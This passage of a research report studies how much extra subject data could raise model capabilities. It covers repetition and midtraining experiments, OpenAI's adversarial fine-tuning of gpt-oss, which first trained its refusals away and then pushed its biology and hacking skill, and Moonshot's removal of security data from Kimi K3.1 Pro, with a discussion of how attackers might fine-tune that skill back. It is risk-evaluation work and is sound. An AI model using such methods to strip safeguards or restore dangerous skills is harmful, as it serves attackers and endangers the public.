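Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, recommend a different order for scarce languages: upsample them heavily at first to speed up learning, then reduce their share before the model overfits. Either schedule can work if it limits the number of passes. Some material may still be worth holding back, because advanced text in a scarce subject could be wasted on a model that has not yet learned the basics. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) resumed training from checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a run, and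 upsampled different groups of examples. The most useful examples were those that a reference model had learned at around the same stage, and some were no more informative than noise at that point in training.

### A law for repeated text

To describe a loss that falls and then rises, the specialised-pretraining researchers split held-out loss into the loss on the training text, which keeps falling, and the gap between training and held-out loss, which keeps growing:

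L = A / T^p + C + G × T^q

T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first two terms add up to the training loss, and the last is the gap. A is the same for every mixture, while C, G, p and q depend on the subject's share of the mixture. Each exponent is an average of one value for specialist text and another for general text, weighted by their shares of the training data.

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives the point where further repetition starts to do harm:

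T* = (p × A / (q × G))^(1 / (p + q))

In the experiments, a higher share brought this point forward. A 10% share of music did best in short runs, 5% in longer ones, and 2% in the longest. An evaluator who tests only one share at one training length could therefore find no gain even though a lower share would have helped. Another power law, a × T^b + c, describes how much fine-tuning then lowers the loss.

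The forecasts were good within this narrow setting. The researchers used only shares up to 5% to predict the whole loss curve for a 10% share, including the start of overfitting at about 70 billion tokens, or 23 passes over the scarce data. They used only the first 120 billion tokens of training to predict that a 2% share would overtake a 5% share at about 280 billion tokens.

Sedova and colleagues chose a different formula, in which repeated text counts as a smaller amount of fresh text. If a collection has D distinct tokens and the model makes n passes over it, its effective size is

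D × [1 + r × (1 − exp(−(n − 1) / r))]

where r is a fitted constant. Early passes count almost in full, later ones add less and less, and the total never exceeds (1 + r) × D. Fitted to the first half of training, their law accounted for 95% of the weighted variation in German loss in the second half, and 88% in maths. When they predicted a larger model than any used in the fitting, those figures fell to 65% and 73%. The law also has a structural weakness. At a fixed share, it predicts that loss will keep falling as training continues, although their own models' loss eventually rose.

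### Do repeats and synthetic text replace fresh text?

Li and colleagues compared repeated text with fresh text while keeping the subject's total share constant. Four passes over a collection of maths text worked nearly as well as one pass over four times as much text. With Wikipedia, loss got clearly worse beyond two passes. Across their four subjects, the best number of passes was higher where the model's loss was lower (correlation −0.94). They suggest that text with more unpredictable detail gives a model more noise to memorise. If so, a subject full of unrelated facts would gain less from repetition than one built on a few recurring methods.

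They also explain part of the disagreement over how many passes are safe. When the amount of training was fixed, larger models overfitted sooner, as Sedova and colleagues had found. When training grew in proportion to model size, as it usually does in practice, larger models tolerated slightly more passes. The limit also moved when the researchers changed how quickly the training adjustments shrank. A limit measured in one setting may therefore not apply to the same subject in another.

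Rewritten text improved general pretraining in the experiments described earlier, but it may help less with a small, specialised dataset. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), duplicating difficult examples improved performance by up to 18%. Adding synthetic examples helped less, and duplicating easy examples made the models worse. Anyone who assumes unlimited synthetic text when estimating how much a skill could grow therefore needs evidence that such text helps in that subject.

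### How much of the gain can come late?

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* tested late training under more favourable conditions than the specialised-pretraining experiments did. It used models with 150 million parameters, 4 billion training tokens and only 4 million tokens of the target text. It measured data efficiency, which is how many times more target text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. Here the standard method trains on all the target text, unmixed, at the end of a single training run.

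| Target text | Target text last, mixed with general text | Best schedule, with some target text early if useful |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Maths | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 |

A change to the last stage achieved the whole gain in code and, on a logarithmic scale, 67% of it in maths and 46% in instruction-following. The case for adding scarce material early therefore depends on the material, and part of the apparent advantage comes from comparing early inclusion with poor fine-tuning.

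It mattered more whether the model had already finished training. Training usually ends by shrinking the adjustments to the parameters almost to nothing, and fine-tuning has to start again from there. Making the target text the last part of the original run instead helped as much as ordinary fine-tuning on almost 10 times as much code, 6 times as much maths or 3 times as many instructions. This option is open to developers but not to outsiders who have only the finished weights. The paper urges developers to release checkpoints from before the final stage, which would give outsiders part of the same advantage.

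Basque is a harmless example at a more realistic scale. It makes up about 0.035% of a large public web crawl and was probably rare in the training of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version on 200 million tokens of Basque. Mixing in general text raised accuracy on a Basque test of everyday reasoning by up to 2 percentage points over training on Basque alone. A tester who used only Basque text would have underestimated how much the model could improve from the same Basque data.

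### Upsampling near the end of pretraining

Midtraining lies between early inclusion and fine-tuning. Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, provided an early public test at a useful scale. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on one trillion tokens. For the last part of training, they dropped the largest and least filtered web collection and gave more room to code and to specialist collections, many of them related to maths. All the models had the same size and total training:

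| Part of training with the new mixture | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Academic exam (MMLU) | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 17.2% | 35.7% | 61.5% |
| Last 5% | 17.0% | 18.5% | 40.2% | 61.1% |
| Last 10% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 43.2% | 60.4% |
| Last 20% | 23.0% | 23.4% | 42.6% | 60.1% |
| Last 30% | 24.6% | 24.2% | 41.8% | 60.4% |

Using the new mixture for the last 20% of training raised the specialist collections' share of the whole run from about 7% to 13%, and code's from 22% to 24%. That modest change raised the maths score by 8 points and lowered the language understanding score by 1.4 points. Maths and programming scores were still improving when upsampling covered the last 30% of training, but the exam score peaked at 10%, so the longest period of upsampling was not the best for general ability.

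Blakeney and colleagues then removed the maths collections from the last 10% of training. The maths score was 11.4%, compared with 20.5% when the collections were included and 14.7% with no upsampling. They conclude that these collections produced most of the model's mathematical skill. But reading comprehension also fell, from 43.4% to 26.5%, which is hard to explain by a loss of mathematical knowledge. The collections may have taught something more general, such as how to handle test questions, in which case some of the gain in the maths score came from that more general skill.

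*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* tested this on models of up to one billion parameters. It added one of five text mixtures during pretraining, fine-tuned the models on a task and measured their loss. The added text helped only with tasks in the same subject. Adding code cut the loss on Python programs from 2.17 to 1.89, and adding maths cut the loss on school maths problems from 0.94 to 0.85 but did not improve the loss on Python. None of the five mixtures, including one of general knowledge and question-answering, noticeably improved the loss on science exam questions. Models given matching material also tended to forget less of the general text during fine-tuning.

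In its experiments on timing, code at 80% of the mixture gave the best result when it started early but did worse than 10% when it started near the end. Early starts also allow more code in total, so this result alone is weak evidence that timing matters. A better comparison uses runs of 128 billion tokens in which code made up 10% of the mixture from 42 billion tokens, 20% from 63 billion or 30% from 84 billion. The two later starts included about 13 billion tokens of code each, against 9 billion for the earliest, yet they gave worse results. The researchers suggest that models become less able to absorb a large change in their training text as training goes on. The training updates also shrank throughout each run, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of how long the model had trained from the effect of the smaller updates.

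### How much exposure does reinforcement learning need?

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score them but no new subject text, so it might offer a way around scarce data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested how far reinforcement learning depends on earlier exposure to the material. The models had 100 million parameters and trained only on artificial arithmetic problems, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. They could present the same calculation as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

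In one experiment, researchers pretrained models on problems set in two kinds of story. The first kind came with problems of 2 to 20 operations. The second appeared only in two-operation problems, and the researchers varied its share of the pretraining data. They then gave every model reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half of them from the second kind of story and some with up to 20 operations. Models pretrained with a 0% or 0.1% share of the second kind did not learn to transfer their skill to it, but a 1% share was enough for models to succeed even on the hardest problems.

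Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's successful attempts, so it cannot teach a model that never succeeds. If an evaluator applied it to a model with almost no exposure to a subject, it would fail, and the evaluator might conclude that the subject was beyond the model. Training the model on a small amount of elementary text first could have made the reinforcement learning work.

The 1% figure is not a reliable guide for large models. In the experiment, 1% was 100 million tokens, which would be less than 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token run, and the experiment cannot show whether the share or the number of tokens matters. The true threshold could also be anywhere between 0.1% and 1%, and it may fall as models grow, like the thresholds for factual recall.

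Zhang and colleagues also distinguished elicitation from new skill. They counted a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts had both the right answer and valid reasoning. Reinforcement learning on problems of familiar length made the first attempt more reliable but did not increase the number solved, so it mainly drew out existing skill. On problems slightly longer than those in pretraining, it increased the number solved beyond what the original model could manage even with many tries.

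With computation held equal, combining midtraining with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems well beyond the original range. *MidTool* (2026) found a similar benefit in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that learned to use software tools. Midtrained models started reinforcement learning with higher scores and improved faster. Those without midtraining nearly caught up on the training tasks but remained behind on separate benchmarks. Equal scores on the tasks used for reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence that earlier data no longer matters.

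### What carries over to hazardous subjects

In the harmless cases, ordinary fine-tuning produced only part of the gain available from scarce material. The size of the shortfall in a hazardous subject would depend first on how much written material exists. The clearest gains from early inclusion came with 300 million distinct tokens. If only a few million tokens of relevant text exist, mixing them in early could repeat them too often, and the developer would lose much of its advantage over an outsider who fine-tunes the finished model. Closely related text could add to the supply, but its value would depend on how much of the skill the two subjects share.

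The benefit of early inclusion also depends on how much the subject differs from ordinary web text. Chemistry gained the least, which the researchers attribute to its similarity to the general text. Parts of biology may be more like chemistry than musical notation in this respect. If so, the penalty for adding biology text late would probably be fairly small, though the total gain from adding it could still be large or small.

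Maths and programming are favourable cases because people write down the steps and a computer can check many of the results. Computer security shares some of these features, so evidence from programming is more relevant to it than to laboratory work. Laboratory workers may never write down what they learn by watching a colleague, handling equipment and noticing when something looks wrong. Repeating published text cannot supply those details, and rewriting it with a model can add only what that model has already learned.

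None of these experiments measured practical skill of that kind. Even if more text produced only a small gain, a model might still learn the work from recorded measurements, video or graded attempts.

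## What have developers found in large deployed models?

Most of the experiments described above used models with at most a few billion parameters, trained for research and never deployed. Two companies have published evidence about much larger models. OpenAI studied gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters, before releasing it in August 2025. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Both companies removed some hazardous material from the training data and planned to let anyone download the models. OpenAI fine-tuned its model to see how capable a determined attacker could make it. Moonshot compared its model with a version trained with that material included.

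### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for biology

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained it further, separately on tasks related to creating biological threats and on hacking puzzles, with a web browser in both cases. They used OpenAI's strongest reinforcement learning methods and fairly small sets of tasks, and did not add a large body of new text.

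Four main tests measured the gains in biology. In the first, the model writes long answers about biological threats. The second covers laboratory know-how that is rarely published. In the third, the model looks for mistakes in published procedures. The fourth covers 52 procedures that PhD scientists had used in their own laboratories and that aren't online, so the model can't look up the answers.

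Scores rose substantially on many of the tests, and most on the written answers, which the released model had refused to give. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a browser. Under the working rule given earlier, most of the biology gain is therefore an elicitation gap. To measure headroom, an evaluator would have to start from the compliant model with a browser and count only the gain from further subject data.

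The study came closest to that on the test of finding mistakes. Early trials showed that this was the model's weakest area compared with experts, so the researchers made extra training data for it. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts. This is some evidence that a lack of training data was not the only cause of the weakness, although the extra data was synthetic and of one kind, and a larger or more varied set might have done better. The researchers also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this made no difference on the two tests where they tried it.

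After this training, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, then a leading OpenAI model, on the test of laboratory know-how and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with a browser. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high biological risk, and this comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over what an attacker could get from them.

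### Why hacking skill barely improved

In computer security, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string. Its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The team also tested models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps. No version of gpt-oss succeeded in any of them without hints, and neither did o3.

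Training the model to comply and giving it a browser had helped most in biology, but they did little here. The released model had never refused these tasks, so training it to comply gained nothing. The fine-tuned model did not try to use the browser 74% of the time, and it found something helpful only 4% of the time. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

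Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, made errors in using its tools, overlooked hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues describe these as failures of general agentic skill, the ability to carry out a long task by taking actions and reacting to the results. Training on more documents about software flaws would presumably not stop a model from giving up too early.

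gpt-oss may still have had room to improve at security. The set of 264 puzzles was tiny compared with a change in security's share of the training data, and it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The result also leaves open whether security data is of little use to any model or only to one that lacks the general skill to apply it.

### Did halving the biology data matter?

The second piece of evidence concerns two changes OpenAI had made to the pretraining data for gpt-oss. It applied a filter, first built for the earlier model GPT-4o, to remove hazardous material, especially dangerous biological knowledge. It also cut several ordinary biology datasets roughly in half.

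OpenAI's o4-mini scored about the same as gpt-oss on two general tests, but its biology data had not been halved in this way. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same training to comply and compared the two models in biology. If the halving had done much harm, gpt-oss should have scored lower, but the two scored about the same, so the researchers concluded that the halving had no substantial effect. They cautiously suggested that an attacker might not gain quickly from pretraining gpt-oss further on biology text.

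Halving is a small change for a test of this kind. If biology scores followed the slope that Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia questions, the halving would have lowered gpt-oss's score by about 3 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so they could easily have missed a loss of that size. On the same slope, a tenfold increase in biology text would add 10 points, and a hundredfold increase would add 20. So the comparison would look the same whether headroom was close to zero or quite large.

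The two models also differ in other ways, any of which could have hidden a loss. For instance, slightly better reasoning could make up for slightly less knowledge. Matching the models on general tests only partly solves this, because one of the two tests, GPQA, includes graduate-level biology questions. Choosing models with equal GPQA scores therefore partly means choosing models that are equally good at biology. A data ablation would avoid the problem.

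Even if the halving did no harm, the filter's effect would remain unknown. The filter came from an older model, so o4-mini may well have had it too, in which case comparing the two models could not reveal its effect. The halving reduced the data on a broad subject, whereas the filter aimed to remove all the data on a narrow part of it. In O'Brien and colleagues' much smaller models, a filter of that kind lowered scores on the proxy questions by 8.5 to 13 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on the filtered-out documents might improve the model beyond what reinforcement learning achieved.

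So the inference holds, at best, for someone who restores the ordinary biology text to its former level. OpenAI did not test the effect of restoring the filtered documents or raising the share of biology far above normal. A developer could test the inference properly by continuing to pretrain two copies of gpt-oss, one on the filtered documents and one on unrelated scientific text, and comparing them with refusals removed and a browser available to both.

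### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's evidence is closer to a data ablation. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training (training after pretraining), mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recounts that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security text in the general midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

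The removal therefore came late, in midtraining and reinforcement learning. Any security text in Kimi K3's original pretraining data presumably still shaped the released model. If Moonshot started from a finished copy of K3, the new model would also have inherited anything K3 learned about security in its own midtraining. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) refers more loosely to removal from the "training corpus", which could give the impression that the model was never trained on such text.

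Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which a model gets the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint. The model solves the task if it manages to run code of its own choosing on the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports four scores, including one for a rival open-weight model:

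| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test had 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the scores. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 after rounding, which would be an odd coincidence if the test had an unrelated number of tasks. If the test had 21, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks.

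A difference of two tasks in 21 can easily arise by chance. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar ones, a rough 95% range for the true effect of filtering runs from a loss of about 30 points to a gain of about 11. The scores would also fit a test with 42 tasks, which would give a narrower range that still includes no effect. Moonshot took the gap as evidence that filtering had reduced the model's skill. That is plausible, since removing practice at a skill should make a model worse at it, but these scores are weak evidence of how much worse. Kimi K3 and the released K3.1 Pro differ by ten tasks, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

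### General progress and security data

Taken at face value, scores rise 57.2 points from Kimi K3 to the version of K3.1 Pro that was also trained on the removed data. The released model gained 47.7 of those points (83%) without that data. The other 9.5 points (17%) are the released model's headroom, at least for restoring the same data.

Allowing three attempts makes differences near the top of the scale look smaller. If we assume for simplicity that every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 13% for Kimi K3, 43% for the released K3.1 Pro and 54% for the version without the removal. By this measure, the removed data would account for 28% of the rise, still well under half.

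According to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, Moonshot attributes the remaining skill to general coding and long debugging sessions. That makes sense, because much of the work in exploiting a flaw is ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, running it and working out why it crashed. But the released model could also draw on security text from pretraining and on anything the removal missed. The 83% therefore includes an unknown contribution from security data, so it can't all be credited to general progress, and the rest doesn't measure the full value of that data.

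Tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports, support the emphasis on general skill. These scores are for K3 and K3.1 Pro:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 13% | 67% |
| Computer security (CyberGym-E2E-AA) | 58% | 95% |
| Computer security, combined index | 41% | 64% |
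| Work in business software (AutomationBench-AA) | 58% | 73% |
| Difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 47% | 52% |
| Physics problems (CritPt) | 23% | 25% |

The largest gain was in coding tasks that need many steps. Security scores also rose, even though Moonshot had removed security data from the new training. Scores on the academic and physics questions hardly moved. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if Moonshot's extra training mainly taught the model to carry out long tasks. It doesn't prove that explanation, because Artificial Analysis could not test the version trained with the security data included.

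Kimi K3 had already improved in the areas where gpt-oss was weak. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it was more consistent than GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, at keeping track of its progress during long attacks, reading tool output correctly and recovering when an approach failed.

### When subject data needs general skill

The two companies' results fit together if data on security is worth more to a model that has the general skill to use it. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that solving a task requires both the general skill to complete it and the right knowledge of security, and that the chance of success is the product of the two:

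P = g × k

where g is the chance that the model's general skill is sufficient and k is the chance that its knowledge is. Suppose also that extra security data raises k from 0.5 to 0.8. For a model with poor general skill, with g at 0.2, success rises from 10% to 16%. For a model with g at 0.9, the same data raises success from 45% to 72%. The headroom is 6 points in the first case and 27 in the second, although both models learned the same things.

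If skill in security works anything like this, there is no single correct way to divide Kimi's improvement into a part due to general skill and a part due to data, because each makes the other more valuable. The published scores aren't enough to test this idea. Moonshot would also need a version of the weaker Kimi K3 trained without the security data. If removing the data lowered K3's score much less than K3.1 Pro's, that would be good evidence that the value of the data grows with general skill.

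In the meantime, the model is a reason to doubt that a small gain from fine-tuning will stay small. Gpt-oss may have gained little from 264 security challenges because it was a poor agent. A later model with better general training could gain much more from the same security data. An evaluator who measured headroom on the earlier model would not foresee this, much as with the small protein models.

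Removing the relevant text from training data may hurt a model more in biology than in security, where general programming teaches much of the same skill. The biology proxy questions in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment depend mainly on recalling facts, which a model can't work out by debugging for longer. But long laboratory projects need both factual recall and general skill, so improving general skill could also make a model's existing biological knowledge more useful.

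### Could fine-tuning restore what Moonshot removed?

Moonshot's comparison of two finished models shows what the removal did before release, but not whether someone could undo it. Maier's and AsiaOne's accounts of the work mention no attempt to restore the lost skill by fine-tuning. Anyone with enough computing power can now try, because Moonshot has published the weights, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports.

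Three facts suggest that recovery would be fairly easy. Moonshot removed the material from the last stages of training, the stages an outsider can imitate most closely. The model still has the general coding skill that exploits depend on. And the protein models recovered with little further training, even though they had lost far more of their subject.

The main obstacle is the model's size, because even a short fine-tuning run needs enough hardware to hold about 3 trillion parameters in memory. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk from the largest open-weight models therefore comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Those attackers would also need suitable tasks for reinforcement learning, which take expertise to build. But once one group has fine-tuned a model successfully, it can publish the new weights, and others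 can use them without repeating the training.

An attacker could make the model more skilled than the version without the removal, which scored 90.5%. That version learned from the security material that happened to be in a general training mixture, and an attacker could add much more. Moonshot's test is too easy to measure much further improvement. If it had 21 tasks, the version without the removal failed only two, so even a much more capable model could pass at most two more.

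Outsiders can fine-tune the released model, but the published accounts do not mention any release of the version without the removal, and the test is Moonshot's own. An outsider who saw a gain would face the same problem as with Evo 2, which had no unfiltered version for comparison. Moonshot could fine-tune both of its versions on the same security material and see whether the gap between them closes, as Maiwald and colleagues did with their protein models.

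Moonshot aims not to release weights that advance the frontier of hacking ability. According to Maier, the company says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison describes the model as released, and fine-tuning could affect whether it meets Moonshot's standard. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before comparing it with o3, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

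OpenAI's figures are no longer a good guide to what fine-tuning could add, because the open-weight models available to attackers have improved so much. Fine-tuned gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. NIST, the US government's standards institute, tested Kimi K3 on a different simulated network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. In a framework developed jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues describe worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. Such a test of K3.1 Pro would start from a model that has already overcome many of the general failures that limited OpenAI's attempt.

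## Can an evaluator predict the gain without training the full model?

Moonshot could measure the effect of its removed data because it had trained Kimi K3.1 Pro both with and without that data. Most evaluators have one finished model and need the score of a second one that nobody has trained. They can estimate that score with less compute by using small models, fine-tuning runs, estimates of how much each training document matters, or results from another subject. Each method relies on an assumption, and an evaluator can often work out in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low if the assumption fails.

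### Measuring the present share

A developer that labels its training data by subject can look up a subject's current share of the data. For an open collection of text, anyone can run a classifier over the documents and count those on the subject, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine. The share depends on whether documents or tokens are counted. Only about half the tokens in their medical documents were medical, so counting whole documents roughly doubles the share.

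False alarms are a bigger problem when the subject is scarce. Suppose a classifier finds all the text on a subject but also flags 0.1% of everything else. A true share of 0.05% then appears as 0.15%, and a true share of 0.2% appears as 0.3%, so a quadrupling looks like a doubling. If the score rose by 8 points over that increase, the evaluator would expect 8 points from every doubling when the real gain is 4, and would overestimate the headroom. Reading a sample of the flagged documents would reveal the error.

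Outsiders can rarely measure what share of a model's training data is relevant to the skill. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the pretraining data of most recent models is not public and that methods for detecting what a model has seen work only partly. For a closed model, the developer has to supply that share.

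### Three small models, three forecasts

The most direct method is to train small models at several shares and extend the curve. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape at higher shares and in larger models.

Take beekeeping as a harmless subject, with invented numbers. A developer trains three small models with beekeeping text at 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the mixture, and they score 30%, 34% and 38% on a multiple-choice test. The developer wants to know what would happen at 1.6%. The scores fit a straight line that gains 4 points with each doubling:

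P = 38 + 4 × log₂(s / 0.2)

where s is the share in percent. They also fit, to within one point, a curve that levels off at 46%:

P = 46 − 16 × (0.05 / s)^0.5

A third possibility is that a fifth of the questions depend on one method, such as diagnosing a sick hive from several signs at once, and that the model learns this method only when the share passes 1%. Until then it guesses on those questions and gets a quarter of them right. Once it learns the method, it gets them all right, and its overall score rises by 15 points.

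| Training share | Straight line | Levelling curve | Levelling curve with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 34% | 35% | 35% |
| 0.2% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 0.4% | 42% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.8% | 46% | 42% | 42% |
| 1.6% | 50% | 43% | 58% |

The headroom from 0.2% to 1.6% is 12, 5 or 20 points, and the three trials can't tell the developer which.

The uncertainty is large even if the straight line is right. With a test of 500 questions, the forecast gain of 12 points has a 95% range of about 3 to 21 from chance alone. With 5,000 questions, the range is about 9 to 15. Both ranges would be narrower if all the models answered the same questions, since some questions are easy for every model. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure* (2025) criticizes most AI evaluations for reporting a single score with no uncertainty. That omission matters more in a forecast, because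 extending the line multiplies the errors.

Adding trials at higher shares helps much more than adding questions. At a share of 0.1%, the line and the levelling curve differ by 0.7 points, and the developer would need about 19,000 questions to detect that reliably. At 0.8%, they differ by 4 points, and about 600 questions would be enough. Only a trial above 1% would reveal the threshold, and only if the small model has one at about the same share as the large model.

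### Choosing the trials

One trial at each share may not be enough. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that skills appeared abruptly and at different points in training, depending on the model's random starting parameters. Larger models acquired the skills more often and earlier. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that starting parameters matter a great deal. If half of all runs at some share would learn a method, the chance of missing it is 50% with one trial and 3% with five. But repeats take more computation. If each small run takes 1% of the computation needed to train the full model, three runs at each of six shares take 18%.

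Developers need fewer training runs if they measure each one at many points. Shukor and colleagues did this when fitting their mixing laws, so each run gave them results for many lengths of training.

The size of the trial models matters too. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) found that results from smaller models considerably improved predictions about larger ones, especially when the sizes were close. Once the researchers had results from models of a similar size, adding results from much smaller ones hardly helped. *Signal and Noise* (2025) warns that on some tests, models rise above chance only with large training budgets. Small trials on such a test would wrongly suggest no headroom.

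*DataDecide* (2025) describes two ways of using small trials to choose training data. One is to compare mixtures at a single small size and assume that the best one will also be best at full size. The other is to train each mixture at several sizes, fit a curve to its results, and compare the curves at the target size. Estimating headroom requires the second method, because the first only shows which mixture is better, not by how much. Some versions of the second method predict the loss first and then convert it into a test score.

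Converting a forecast of loss into a forecast of the score is unreliable for multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the difficulty to the wrong answers. A model's choice depends on how the probability it gives the right answer compares with the probabilities it gives the others. Suppose training raises the right answer's probability from 10% to 20% but raises a tempting wrong answer's from 8% to 22%. The model's loss on the right answer has improved, but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the wrong answers' probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this might be possible, since those probabilities may also follow regular trends.

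### Removing data and adding data

Data ablations measure what a subject's existing text contributes, but if returns diminish, the loss from removing text overestimates the gain from adding the same amount. On the levelling curve, cutting beekeeping from 0.2% to 0.05% of the mixture lowers the score by 8 points, while adding the same amount of text, which brings the share to 0.35%, raises the score by only 2. Even quadrupling the share raises it by only 4. The straight line also gives an overestimate, though a smaller one, because each doubling takes twice as much text as the one before. On that line, the removal lowers the score by 8 points and the equal addition raises it by about 3.

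Below a threshold, deleting data instead underestimates the gain from adding more, as it did for rare facts in Kandpal and colleagues' deletions. If beekeeping text makes up 0.2% of the training data and the model needs 1% to learn the hive-diagnosis method, removing that text won't lower its score on hive-diagnosis questions, but raising the share above 1% would add 15 points.

A single ablation can contain both errors, because some test questions are past the point of diminishing returns while others are still below their thresholds. An evaluator can partly separate the two errors by looking at the questions the unfiltered model fails. If the model's score on those questions is no better than guessing, the ablation gives no evidence about how it would do on them with more data.

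### The emergence law

An evaluator can fine-tune existing small models on increasing amounts of data instead of training new ones from scratch. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to forecast a skill that no available model yet shows. If every model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. But the researchers found that fine-tuning makes a skill appear in weaker models than it would without fine-tuning, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones.

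Their formula for the score is

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the score of a model without the skill. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises at a rate set by A. The second formula, which they call an emergence law, describes how E moves with D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

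The researchers fit k, α, C, A and B to many fine-tuning runs. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model would show the skill without fine-tuning.

For instance, suppose the skill appears at a loss of 2.1 with 4,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.0 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 250. If α is 1, each fourfold cut in data lowers the loss at which the skill appears by 0.1. With five examples, that loss would be about 1.62, so the evaluator would expect future models to show the skill once their loss is below 1.62.

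Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same family. On all four tests, the predicted point of emergence was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They also left out the better checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the law worked with models that had used 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the skill. The gap was 3.9 times for school maths, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for everyday reasoning. They note that OpenAI predicted performance 1,000 times ahead in computation, but on tasks where models had already begun to improve.

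An error of 0.1 nats can be large in practice. In a trial on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 models. The largest has 70 billion parameters and solved only 0.16% of the problems without fine-tuning. They predicted that the skill would appear 0.15 nats beyond that model, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, 0.1 nats is close to a threefold difference in model size. Nobody could check the forecast, because Llama 2 has no larger model.

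### Can the law forecast a change in data?

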